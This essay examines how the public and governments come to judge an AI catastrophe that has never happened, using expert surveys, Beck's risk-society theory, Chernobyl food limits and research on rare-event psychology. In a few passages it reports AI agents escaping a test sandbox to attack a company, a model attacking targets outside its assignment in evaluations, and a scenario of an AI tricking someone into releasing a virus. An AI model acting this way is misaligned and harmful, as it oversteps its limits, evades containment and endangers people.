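# How the public and governments come to take AI catastrophe seriously before it has happened

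## What it means for a catastrophe to be unobserved

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems, or people using them, kill on a mass scale, cause human extinction or permanently end human control. No such event has happened, but the idea is decades old. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any human could design even smarter machines, and he added the condition that it remain controllable. The idea reached politics much later. In May 2023 many of the best-known AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pollsters have since found that large shares of the public think such an outcome is likely, and governments have begun to legislate about it.

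People mostly learn how dangerous something is from how often it has gone wrong. Insurers, for example, price car insurance using records of millions of crashes. No AI catastrophe has happened, so anyone who wants to estimate its probability, or to dismiss the risk, has to rely on other evidence.

### Hidden hazards and events that have not happened

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock into houses. Nobody can see or smell it, and a family can live above it for thirty years without noticing. But a detector in the cellar registers it, and epidemiologists can compare lung cancer among people who breathed more of it and people who breathed less. Radon and fallout from a nuclear explosion are both invisible hazards. They are present today, but people can't sense them and know of them only through instruments and theory.

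No city has a record of large asteroid strikes to measure, but asteroids have hit other places. Astronomers can therefore count craters and objects still in orbit to estimate how often an asteroid of a given size should hit a given patch of ground. An AI catastrophe lacks even these similar events. It is unobserved in the full sense, because no disaster of its kind has ever occurred and there is no frequency of past cases from which to estimate its probability.

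The risk of an AI catastrophe is much harder to prove than the presence of radon, which a detector can measure. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, and no instrument can check that estimate. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to proof or disproof.

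Her objection is strong against a probability estimate given on its own. Suppose humanity survives the next ten years. Someone who had put the risk of extinction at 10% would have expected survival nine times in ten, and someone who had put it at 0.1% would have expected it 999 times in a thousand, so survival would favour the lower estimate by only 1.11 to 1. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Claims about the steps leading to a catastrophe are easier to test. For instance, researchers can predict whether an AI system can design a working virus, then run a test that could prove them wrong.

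### How little a clean record proves

The weakness of a quiet history as evidence can be put exactly. Let p be the chance of the event in any one year, the same every year and independent of earlier years. The chance of n years in a row without the event is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians ask how large p could be before such a run became implausible, and by convention they draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

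p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the world has had about four years with widely used systems like it. For n = 4 the bound is about 53%, so four years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly probabilities higher than that. Counting from the first electronic computers of the 1940s gives n = 80 and a bound of about 3.7%. At that rate, a catastrophe within nineteen years would still be more likely than not. Hubinger's 10% over a decade, spread evenly, is about 1% a year, and ruling it out would take about 280 years without a catastrophe.

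None of this is evidence that the probability is high. The bound is only an upper limit, and the record would look the same if the true probability were zero.

For AI, the calculation also overstates how much a record without catastrophe shows, because both of its assumptions fail. One is that p stays constant. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Hubinger as calling the risk from present models low, but he worries about their successors. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, distinguishes dangers that recur every year, such as asteroids, from dangers tied to a one-time event, such as the creation of a particular system. If the danger comes from a system that nobody has built yet, the years without a catastrophe before it is built are little evidence that it will be safe.

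The other assumption is that somebody would be there to record the event. Anyone who looks back over human history will find no human extinction, whatever the yearly chance of one was, so its absence is almost worthless as evidence that the chance was low. But a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people to record it, so the absence of one is some evidence that such disasters are unlikely.

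### What estimates rest on instead

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) concedes that there are no established methods for judging AI's future well, and recommends combining several noisy methods.

A causal model sets out the steps from the present to the disaster and estimates how likely each one is. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Scripps News that a much smarter system might trick a person into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, replied that sequence, temperature and ordering all have to be right and that such a project would more likely fail. The exchange is useful because it concerns something biologists know about, but it settles only one path. Believers in the risk can always say that a superhuman opponent would find another.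 They may be correct, but an argument that still holds after every named path is ruled out becomes more open to Khlaaf's complaint.

People can also reason by analogy, but the answer depends heavily on which analogy they pick. AI looks safe compared with earlier inventions, none of which has killed everyone, and much more dangerous compared with the arrival of a more capable species. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning and found that their opinions fell into two clusters along this line. Some regarded AI as a controllable tool, believing that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can switch them off. Others regarded it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation. People in the "tool" camp also knew less of the research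 literature on AI safety. This might be because knowing less makes people calmer or because calm people see no reason to read it, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show which.

Forecasters also look for precursors, smaller events that tend to come before the large one. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI escaped an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Smartmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*). This may have been an early stage of losing control, or just a poorly contained test. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tracking such events helps only if they are precursors, and with no catastrophe on record, nobody can check whether they are.

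The remaining option is to ask experts who have weighed all of the above. Unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out the next morning whether it rained, someone who forecasts extinction by 2100 never gets a score in time to learn from it. Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring as a substitute. Two teams of proven forecasters each predict the other's median answer, so they get a result within days and have a reason to think hard. But the score measures how well the teams predict each other, and they can agree on a wrong answer.

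### Expert estimates and their spread

People in the industry call their personal estimate of the odds of an AI catastrophe p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes it as a best guess and says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work behind modern AI, said that a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade is not unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

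Individual estimates cited by Field range from effectively zero, from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. According to Smartmania, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10% and finds his own number absurdly high.

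Surveys give a steadier picture. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, polls researchers who publish at the leading AI venues. In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some of them how likely it was that future progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others, chosen at random, got a version that named human inability to control AI as the cause, or one that added a 100-year limit. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026; Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports them.

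The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people predict. Its 2022 tournament, summarised in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, compared forecasts from experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on questions that resolve within about two years. The tournament counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained. In May and June 2026, the institute instead asked its standing panel whether an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the people alive within five years, as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes.

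| When | Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2022 | AI experts, institute's tournament | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 3% |
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters, same tournament | Extinction through AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Autumn 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment through AI, no date | 5% |
| Autumn 2023 | 661 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | The same, through inability to control AI | 10% |
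| Autumn 2023 | 655 AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment through AI within 100 years | 5% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers (Portfolio) | Extinction or similar disempowerment through AI, no date | 10% |
| May–June 2026 | Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-related death of over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

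The averages (16.2% in 2023 and 18.3% in 2024 on the general question) are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. In 2024, 26% put the chance at 25% or more.

The 2023 rows are inconsistent. The median estimate for extinction through loss of control is twice the median for extinction from AI by any route, although the first is one form of the second and so cannot be more probable. Respondents like round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move a median from 5% to 10%, but the means differ in the same direction. Grace and colleagues also cite a far larger effect among college graduates, whose estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The low answers came from people who had first seen example odds of rare events. Specialists have probably thought more about the risk,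 and their answers would probably vary less with the question, but nobody seems to know how much less.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10% in 2024. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, the median answer before the talk was between 40% and 60%. The samples may also be biased in the other direction. Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, are probably underrepresented in the AI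 Impacts sample.

Discussion does not close the gap either. The tournament paid participants to persuade one another, and few changed their minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later attempt with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group changed its estimate much. Much of their disagreement is about timing, since their median forecasts for severe harm to humanity from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

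Some alarming figures concern much smaller events. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. But the study counted any loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, according to its summary, *Prioritizing risks from AI*.

Risk analysts usually classify events such as asteroid strikes as "low-probability, high-consequence." Using that label for AI catastrophe means accepting an estimate closer to the superforecasters' 0.38% than to the AI researchers' 10%, which is roughly the chance of rolling a total of five with two dice. Neither estimate settles the question, since the superforecasters proved themselves on short-range questions and the researchers' expertise is in AI rather than in forecasting. Psychologists know a lot about how people misjudge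 rare events, but they can call a judgment mistaken only when they know the true probability, and no one knows it for AI catastrophe.

### Belief, concern, salience, support and uptake

People can believe one of these estimates without acting on it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, describes such a person. She is loading the dishwasher when she hears that a senior researcher puts the odds of human extinction within ten years above one in ten. She accepts this, and perhaps mentions it to whoever is in the room. Within the hour she asks a chatbot to draft an email. If a pollster called, she would sincerely say that AI might well destroy humanity.

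A person may believe that AI could cause a catastrophe without being concerned about it or finding it salient. Concern means saying that one worries about a risk, and the worry may be brief. Salience is how high an issue ranks among those that people think about or vote on. Experts also show a gap between belief and salience. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry, although the AI Impacts surveys suggest that many in the field think it far from negligible.

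Support, meaning agreement with a particular measure, does not follow from belief either. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the risk was 10%, yet 34% of researchers said faster AI progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, the same share as chose slower progress. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that the American public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

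Policy uptake means that a risk has entered official assessments, institutions, duties or prohibitions. It can lag far behind public support. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely American voters about a proposed bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, 68% were in favour. The bill's sponsors had not yet introduced it in Congress.

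## Hazards known only through experts: the risk-society view

Almost everyone who believes AI could kill them got the idea from someone else, because nobody can tell by looking at a chatbot whether its successor could design a virus. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck thought people depend on experts to learn about most of the dangers that modern industry creates, and that this dependence changes politics. His book on the subject came out in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and sold about 60,000 copies within five years.

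### Beck's argument

Beck (1992), in *Risk Society*, contrasts modern hazards with the filth of older cities. Sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century reportedly choked on its fumes instead of drowning, and anyone could smell that the river was dangerous. Radioactivity and pesticide residues, like radon, are invisible, and some of the damage may appear only in the children of the people who swallowed them. Beck calls the theories, experiments and instruments that detect them the "sensory organs" of science.

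Suppose a laboratory finds pesticide in the breast milk of a woman in suburban Munich. For Beck, this becomes a risk only once somebody traces the pesticide to the farms and chemical companies it came from, and people agree that mothers should not have to put up with it. A poor person knows they are poor without asking a sociologist, but this woman cannot trace the pesticide herself and has to rely on chemists, who may be wrong or disagree with one another.

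Whoever controls the rules of proof therefore has a great deal of power. In *World at Risk*, Beck calls these rules, and the institutions that apply them, the relations of definition. They settle what counts as a hazard, who must prove it and who pays, and he treats them as a form of domination. In his clearest example, people with the same disease and the same pollutants in their lungs could get opposite verdicts in Japan and Germany. Japanese judges accepted a statistical correlation between pollution and certain diseases as proof of cause, and ordered factories to pay large sums. German victims had to show which producer's substance had caused which illness, and mostly could not.

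### Chernobyl and the limits on food

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded. About 200 people developed acute radiation sickness and 28 of them died, an immediate toll that Carter (1993), in *Risk and the New Modernity*, compares to a minor air disaster. But wind carried the fallout across Europe, and rain washed it onto pasture. Cows that grazed there produced contaminated milk that looked and tasted normal.

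Governments had to decide how much contamination was too much, and they disagreed. West Germany's radiation protection commission recommended a limit of 500 becquerels of iodine-131 per litre of milk (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), while the state of Hesse set the limit at 20. Milk with 100 becquerels per litre was therefore safe by the federal standard but unfit to drink in Hesse. Limits also varied for caesium, which stays radioactive much longer.

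| Authority, 1986 | Food | Limit (becquerels of caesium per kilogram) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Food in general | 300 |
| European Community | Imported milk and baby food | 370 |
| European Community | Other imported food | 600 |
| Britain | Sheep meat | 1,000 |
| Norway, from November | Reindeer meat | 6,000 |

A short calculation lies behind such limits. Let D be the extra radiation dose that an authority will let a person receive from food in a year, k the dose from swallowing one becquerel, and m the number of kilograms of contaminated food that the person eats in a year. The highest permissible contamination, L, is then

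L = D / (k × m)

For an adult and caesium-137, k is about 0.000013 millisieverts. If D is 1 millisievert, the Swedish limit protects someone who eats up to 256 kilograms of contaminated food a year, a large share of a normal diet. The Norwegian limit protects someone who eats up to about 13 kilograms of reindeer a year. Most Norwegians ate far less reindeer than that, but Sami herding families ate it several times a week, so officials had to give them separate dietary advice.

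Scientists can work out k, but D is a decision about how much harm to tolerate, and m depends on whose diet the authority has in mind. Beck makes a similar complaint about a German report that found lead exposure harmless "on average", since an average can hide high exposure among some people.

Beck exaggerates when he calls acceptable levels a way of not having a clue. The value of k is real knowledge, and some of the differences between countries reflected what people there ate. His objection to setting limits one substance at a time is stronger. He imagines a gang of poisoners who stand over their victim and assure the judge that each of them stayed under the limit.

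### Harm without a culprit

Pollution often has many contributors, none of whom is held responsible. Nitrate builds up in soil when farmers spread fertiliser, but European farm policy and low prices push them to produce more, chemical companies sell them the fertiliser, and the authorities license it, so each can blame another. Beck, in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, calls this organised irresponsibility, meaning that institutions have responsibilities yet escape the consequences. Galantino, in *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era*, argues that the concept is still useful for decisions whose harm nobody can trace to a guilty party.

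AI companies sometimes explain their conduct much as those farmers might. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of new technologies at University College London, used Beck's phrase in the title of a 2024 lecture, *The organised irresponsibility of artificial intelligence*.

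The comparison has limits, since only a few companies build the most advanced models. Investigators could probably name the developer of a model that caused a disaster more easily than the source of nitrate in a well. Responsibility becomes harder to assign once other companies have modified the model and a stranger has misused it.

### Staging a catastrophe in advance

Beck distinguishes a catastrophe from a risk, which is the anticipation of one. A risk therefore has political effects only when people picture the catastrophe. Somebody has to help them do so with images, models, news reports or campaigns, which Beck calls staging. The word does not imply that the danger is fake. Beck's *Living and coping with world risk society* argues that people who expect a disaster feel compelled to act even if their world is objectively safer than any before it. His *Emancipatory catastrophism* adds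 the hopeful possibility that fear of a shared disaster, such as climate change, can lead people to adopt common norms.

The one-sentence statement of 2023 staged AI catastrophe in this sense. It offered no new evidence, but it had famous signatories, some of whom ran AI companies. These company heads fit Beck's theory poorly, because the industrialists he describes mostly deny that their products are dangerous. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch gives a cynical explanation in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. It compares the heads of AI companies to those of tobacco companies and suggests that the AI heads promoted the story because they saw how powerful it was. It presents this motive as likely, not documented. Even if the motive were proven, the danger could still be real. Beck's theory helps us see who gains from a warning, but not whether the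 warning is true.

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens reached a similar view of modern danger. In *Runaway World*, his 1999 lectures, he separates external risk, which comes from nature, from manufactured risk, which people create as their knowledge changes the world. Farmers have centuries of experience with bad harvests, but nobody has much experience with a new technology. Giddens also described a problem for those who give warnings. When the danger is real, they have to make a fuss before anyone will act, but if the action works, nothing happens and they look like scaremongers. AI researchers whose warnings led to effective safeguards would likewise struggle to show that the safeguards had prevented anything.

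### Who defines the danger of AI

Beck's questions about pollutants also apply to AI, beginning with who measures the hazard. The companies that build AI systems do most of the measuring. Before releasing a model, they run capability evaluations, which test whether it can, for example, break into a computer network or help someone make a weapon. They publish results in a system card. Outside bodies also run tests, but they usually need the company's cooperation. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to The Next Web, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs. Ordinary users could not have discovered this, because the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

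The instruments also have limits. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need for them. In May 2026 it warned that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, much as a Geiger counter at the top of its scale shows only that the radiation is at least that high. It is also hard to know how well laboratory results apply outside the laboratory. Beck points out that guinea pigs are three to five thousand times more sensitive to the dioxin TCDD than hamsters, so neither animal shows how much a person can tolerate. Similarly, testing a model in a simulated network leaves some doubt about what it would do in a real one.

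The companies also set most of the thresholds. OpenAI named Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, on a scale that OpenAI wrote. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, since a model may help capable attackers without enabling them to invent a new weapon. But the threshold judgment determines which precautions apply, and it depends on where Anthropic drew the line. Company thresholds also usually apply to one model at a time, which invites Beck's objection about the poisoners, because ten models could each pass and together pose a danger that no single evaluation covers.

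When a catastrophe has never happened, who bears the burden of proof may matter more than any measurement. A drug company has to show regulators that a medicine is safe enough before selling it, and it can do so with clinical trials. Nobody can prove whether an AI model will ever contribute to a catastrophe. The developer therefore cannot release the model if it must first prove safety, but it can if critics must prove danger to stop it. A regulator can make this choice less stark by asking for evidence about particular steps towards a catastrophe, but somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

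Companies hold the unreleased models and the records of what those models did in testing, and outsiders see only what the companies choose to show. This has begun to change. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies embed third-party evaluators, and committed his own company to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could catch a misleading system card. But the promises are voluntary, so either company can withdraw them, and seeing the evidence does not give an evaluator the right to set a threshold or stop a release.

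Nobody has a good answer to who would pay for an AI disaster. Nuclear plant operators do buy insurance, so Beck's claim that private insurers will not cover the plants is too strong. But many countries cap what operators owe after an accident and leave the public to bear the rest. An AI disaster that killed millions would bankrupt any company before it could compensate the victims, and extinction would leave no one to compensate. Even for smaller harms, victims may struggle to prove cause. The European Commission once proposed a directive that would have let courts presume, in some cases, that an AI provider's fault had caused the damage, a rule similar to the Japanese one, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

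### What sociologists have made of AI

Scholars have applied Beck's ideas to AI mostly by interpretation. In *AI and cybersecurity*, Vulpe, Rughiniș and colleagues analysed articles on these topics in the technology magazine WIRED and found several of Beck's themes, including risks that cross borders and sectors, changes in public trust, and a tendency to leave individuals to deal with risk themselves. This is good evidence of how one magazine writes about these topics, but readers who look for Beck's themes are likely to find some.

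In *Generative AI as a tool and as a social actor*, Saponaro (2026) extends the theory to what he calls post-human risk. Generative AI produces harmful content and helps people distribute it, and it can also pose as a human member of society. The dangers he lists, such as the reproduction of prejudice and the dominance of mainstream culture, are far less severe than mass death. Researchers can also observe their effects now, so these dangers resemble Beck's pollutants more closely than an AI catastrophe does.

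The sociologist Volker Schmidt, of the National University of Singapore, addresses extinction. KeAi's *Taming AI with morals* (2025) quotes his conclusion that if the risks described by leading experts are real, there is little reason to expect politics or ethics to contain them. Although Schmidt is a professional sceptic about institutions, he has to trust technical specialists on whether the risks are real.

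### Objections and replies

*Risk Society* contains many examples but hardly any tests of its claims. Beck writes, for instance, that a society facing inescapable hazards swings between hysteria and indifference, but a poll that found either panic or boredom would fit this claim. *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'* calls the risk-society perspective "a well-worn academic currency", though its wide use is no evidence that it is correct.

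Defenders can reply that some of his narrower claims are testable. If rules of proof shape what counts as a hazard, then the same contamination should be officially dangerous under one set of rules and acceptable under another. The German milk limits and the Japanese court cases fit this prediction well, but they give little support to his much larger claim that conflict over risks is displacing conflict over wealth.

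Another case from Chernobyl counts against Beck's picture of laypeople as helpless. In June 1986 the British government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and expected to lift the ban after three weeks. Its scientists had assumed that the soil would hold the caesium, as clay does. But the hill soil was acid and peaty, so the caesium kept passing into the grass and then into the sheep, and the last restrictions ended only in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that officials had ignored much of what the farmers knew about their land and animals. Even without being able to measure caesium, the farmers could use the scientists' mistakes to judge how far to trust them.

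Critics also accuse Beck of wavering about whether risks are real. He states that risks do not exist independently, as things do. Yet he had earlier insisted that death rates rise with sulphur dioxide levels above 300 micrograms per cubic metre, whether or not scientists can prove the cause of any single death. The two positions are compatible if "hazard" means the gas and its effects on people's lungs, and "risk" means the public judgement about how serious the hazard is and who should be held responsible for it. Beck does not keep to this distinction consistently. It also limits his theory, which can explain why a government decides to act on AI but cannot be used to judge whether the danger justifies acting.

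Critics also challenge Beck on inequality. His best-known line is "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic", and they reply that poor people live closer to the chimneys. But *Risk Society* itself describes risks as accumulating at the bottom of society and cites the toxic gas disaster in the Indian city of Bhopal, and Beck later called climate change both hierarchical and democratic. Egner, in *Enforced Cosmopolitanization and the Staging of Risks*, still finds his hope for global cooperation idealistic and Eurocentric, because countries disagree about which dangers matter. The essay collection *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Lübken and colleagues, 2011) includes a piece on how well the theory applies outside the Global North.

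Beck replies that the main inequality is between the people who decide to run a risk and those who have to live with it. This distinction fits AI well. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, but an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would probably kill more people where hospitals are scarce. In both cases, most of the victims would have had no part in the decision to build the AI system.

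### A danger that leaves no trace

Most of Beck's hazards, like radon, have already harmed people whom doctors can study. But experts have no past disasters that connect an AI model's evaluation scores to a catastrophe, so even they cannot fully check their own judgement.

Beck considered one disaster that had not yet happened, nuclear war. He notes that its threat leaves no tangible trace beforehand, while ecological damage shows up early in dying forests and falling land prices. He also argues that the most destructive hazards influence politics even while they are only conjectures, because acting afterwards would be practically impossible. His account of staging and of the rules of proof therefore extends to AI catastrophe, and may fit it better than it fits pollution, since there is less physical evidence to limit either alarm or denial.

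Beck's account of how societies come to recognise a hazard applies less well to AI. He expected hazards to come back, like a boomerang, and harm their producers. Heavy use of chemicals ruins the farmer's own soil, and smog drives guests away from the spa town whose council opposed pollution limits. Such losses turn opponents of regulation into supporters. An AI company may suffer from accidents and leaks, but it loses nothing from a catastrophe that has not happened, and its revenue can grow as its models become more dangerous.

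## Neglect and alarm: how people judge rare dangers

Beck wrote that people who face inescapable hazards swing between hysteria and indifference, but he did not say why they react one way or the other. Some psychologists find that people ignore rare dangers, especially ones they have never experienced. Others find that people who do think about a rare danger fear it almost regardless of how likely it is. A 1993 insurance experiment suggests how both findings can be right.

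### Ignoring what has never happened

In the early 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called availability. It usually works, because common things are easier to remember, but it misleads people when something else makes examples memorable. Tornadoes make the news but asthma deaths rarely do, and Americans in a 1978 study thought that tornadoes killed more people, although asthma killed about twenty times as many.

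People judge a risk partly by how easily they can recall examples, and nobody can remember an AI catastrophe. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites the argument that this habit, known as availability, leads people to neglect new kinds of risk, and also major disasters, which are too rare to leave many memories. But a risk can also seem likely because it is easy to imagine. In 1985 the psychologist Steven Sherman and his colleagues asked students to imagine catching a disease. Those who pictured familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it than those who tried to picture obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. By the same logic, people should find a catastrophe caused by an engineered virus more believable than a gradual loss of human control, whichever is more likely.

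Neglect also depends on how people learn the odds. For *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between two options. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each option. Each press drew a random outcome from that option, and students could press as often as they liked before choosing which option to play for real money, at two cents a point.

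| Option with a rare outcome | Alternative | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, otherwise nothing | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
| 80% chance of winning 4, otherwise nothing | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
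| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The problem in the top row most resembles a disaster. Most students who read about the 10% chance of a large loss accepted a small certain loss to avoid it, while most of those who sampled took the gamble. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Every difference was consistent with people giving a rare outcome too much weight when they read about it and too little when they learn about it by sampling. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap.

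Hertwig and colleagues found two reasons why students neglected rare outcomes. Students stopped early, after a median of 15 draws per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. They also gave more weight to their most recent draws, which seldom included a rare outcome. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%.

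The effect of small samples is easy to calculate. Suppose that an event has a 1% chance of happening on each draw and that a person draws 20 times. The chance of never seeing it is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

If an event has a 1% chance of occurring on each draw and people draw 20 times each, about 82% of them will never see it. Another 16.5% will see it exactly once, so it will seem to them to happen 5% of the time, five times the true rate. Nobody can observe a rate of 1% in 20 draws. Most people will therefore come to think that the event does not happen, and a minority will think that it is common.

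The 82% in the laboratory could ask the others what they had seen, but nobody can learn about an unobserved catastrophe this way, because everyone has lived through the same uneventful years.

One objection is that the students may not have misjudged anything. Fox and Hadar suggested that sampling error explains the gap, and on this view a student who never drew the large loss reasonably ignored it. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain. The dispute makes little difference here, because both explanations predict that people will neglect an event that appears in nobody's sample.

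The small stakes are a more serious limitation. The students could lose at most 64 cents on a draw, and any outcome with a probability of 20% or less counted as rare. The same pattern may still occur outside the laboratory. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that it helps explain why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination. A doctor who has vaccinated 5,000 children knows the same figure, but has a 70% chance of never having seen such a seizure.

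With AI, people get both a description and experience. They read a researcher's estimate that AI may well kill everyone, and then they use a chatbot every day without incident. In later experiments that similarly combined the two, people read that they could either lose 1 point for certain or take a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 points. At first they preferred the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds of seeing the results, they preferred the gamble. If people respond to AI the same way, daily use will gradually weaken the warning's effect. They would be mistaken to discount the warning, because it is about future systems and they are using present ones.

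### Disasters that people leave uninsured

Homeowners neglect rare dangers even when they could lose their houses. In the early 1970s the US government subsidised flood insurance by as much as 90%, yet few people on flood plains bought it. Those who buy it today typically keep it for only two to four years, perhaps because a few years without a flood make it seem unnecessary.

Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that people may not try to find out how likely a disaster is because doing so takes time and effort. Suppose a flood that would do $200,000 of damage has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. A fair premium would be $2,000 a year, so a policy at $1,000 is a bargain. But a homeowner who guesses that the chance is 1 in 10,000 thinks the policy is worth only about $20 a year. That seems too little to justify researching the risk, so she never learns that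 her guess is a hundred times too low.

This explanation applies even more strongly to AI, because a citizen who spends months studying AI risk still has only one vote, whereas a homeowner who studies flood maps can protect her own house.

*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) describes laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One of its explanations is that people do not protect themselves against losses whose probability is below some threshold. If so, the period a warning covers matters a great deal. A 1% chance each year is a 22% chance over 25 years, and people might ignore the first figure and act on the second. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years probably gets more attention than the equivalent yearly figure would.

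Elke Weber, one of the psychologists behind the button experiment, applied this research to climate change in a 2006 paper on why global warming does not scare people yet. She argued that people act against a danger when they feel worried, and that statistics about distant decades worry them much less than personal experience does. She also described a finite pool of worry, in which people who grow more afraid of one danger worry less about others. If the pool is finite, worrying about rent and illness, which people experience directly, leaves them less worry for AI catastrophe.

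Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, treats the misperception and mismanagement of rare catastrophes as a political problem. He contrasts it with the tragedy of the commons, in which people who each follow their own interest use up something they share, such as the fish in a lake. Fishers notice their shrinking catches and can learn with experience to agree on quotas, but a society that waits to learn from its first rare catastrophe may not survive it. Wiener thinks the best argument for acting in advance is this inability to learn from experience, not merely uncertainty. He also warns that careless precautions can create new catastrophic risks.

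The public is often more concerned than experts about familiar dangers. Wiener predicts the reverse for rare catastrophes, and researchers can check this prediction.

### Fear that ignores the odds

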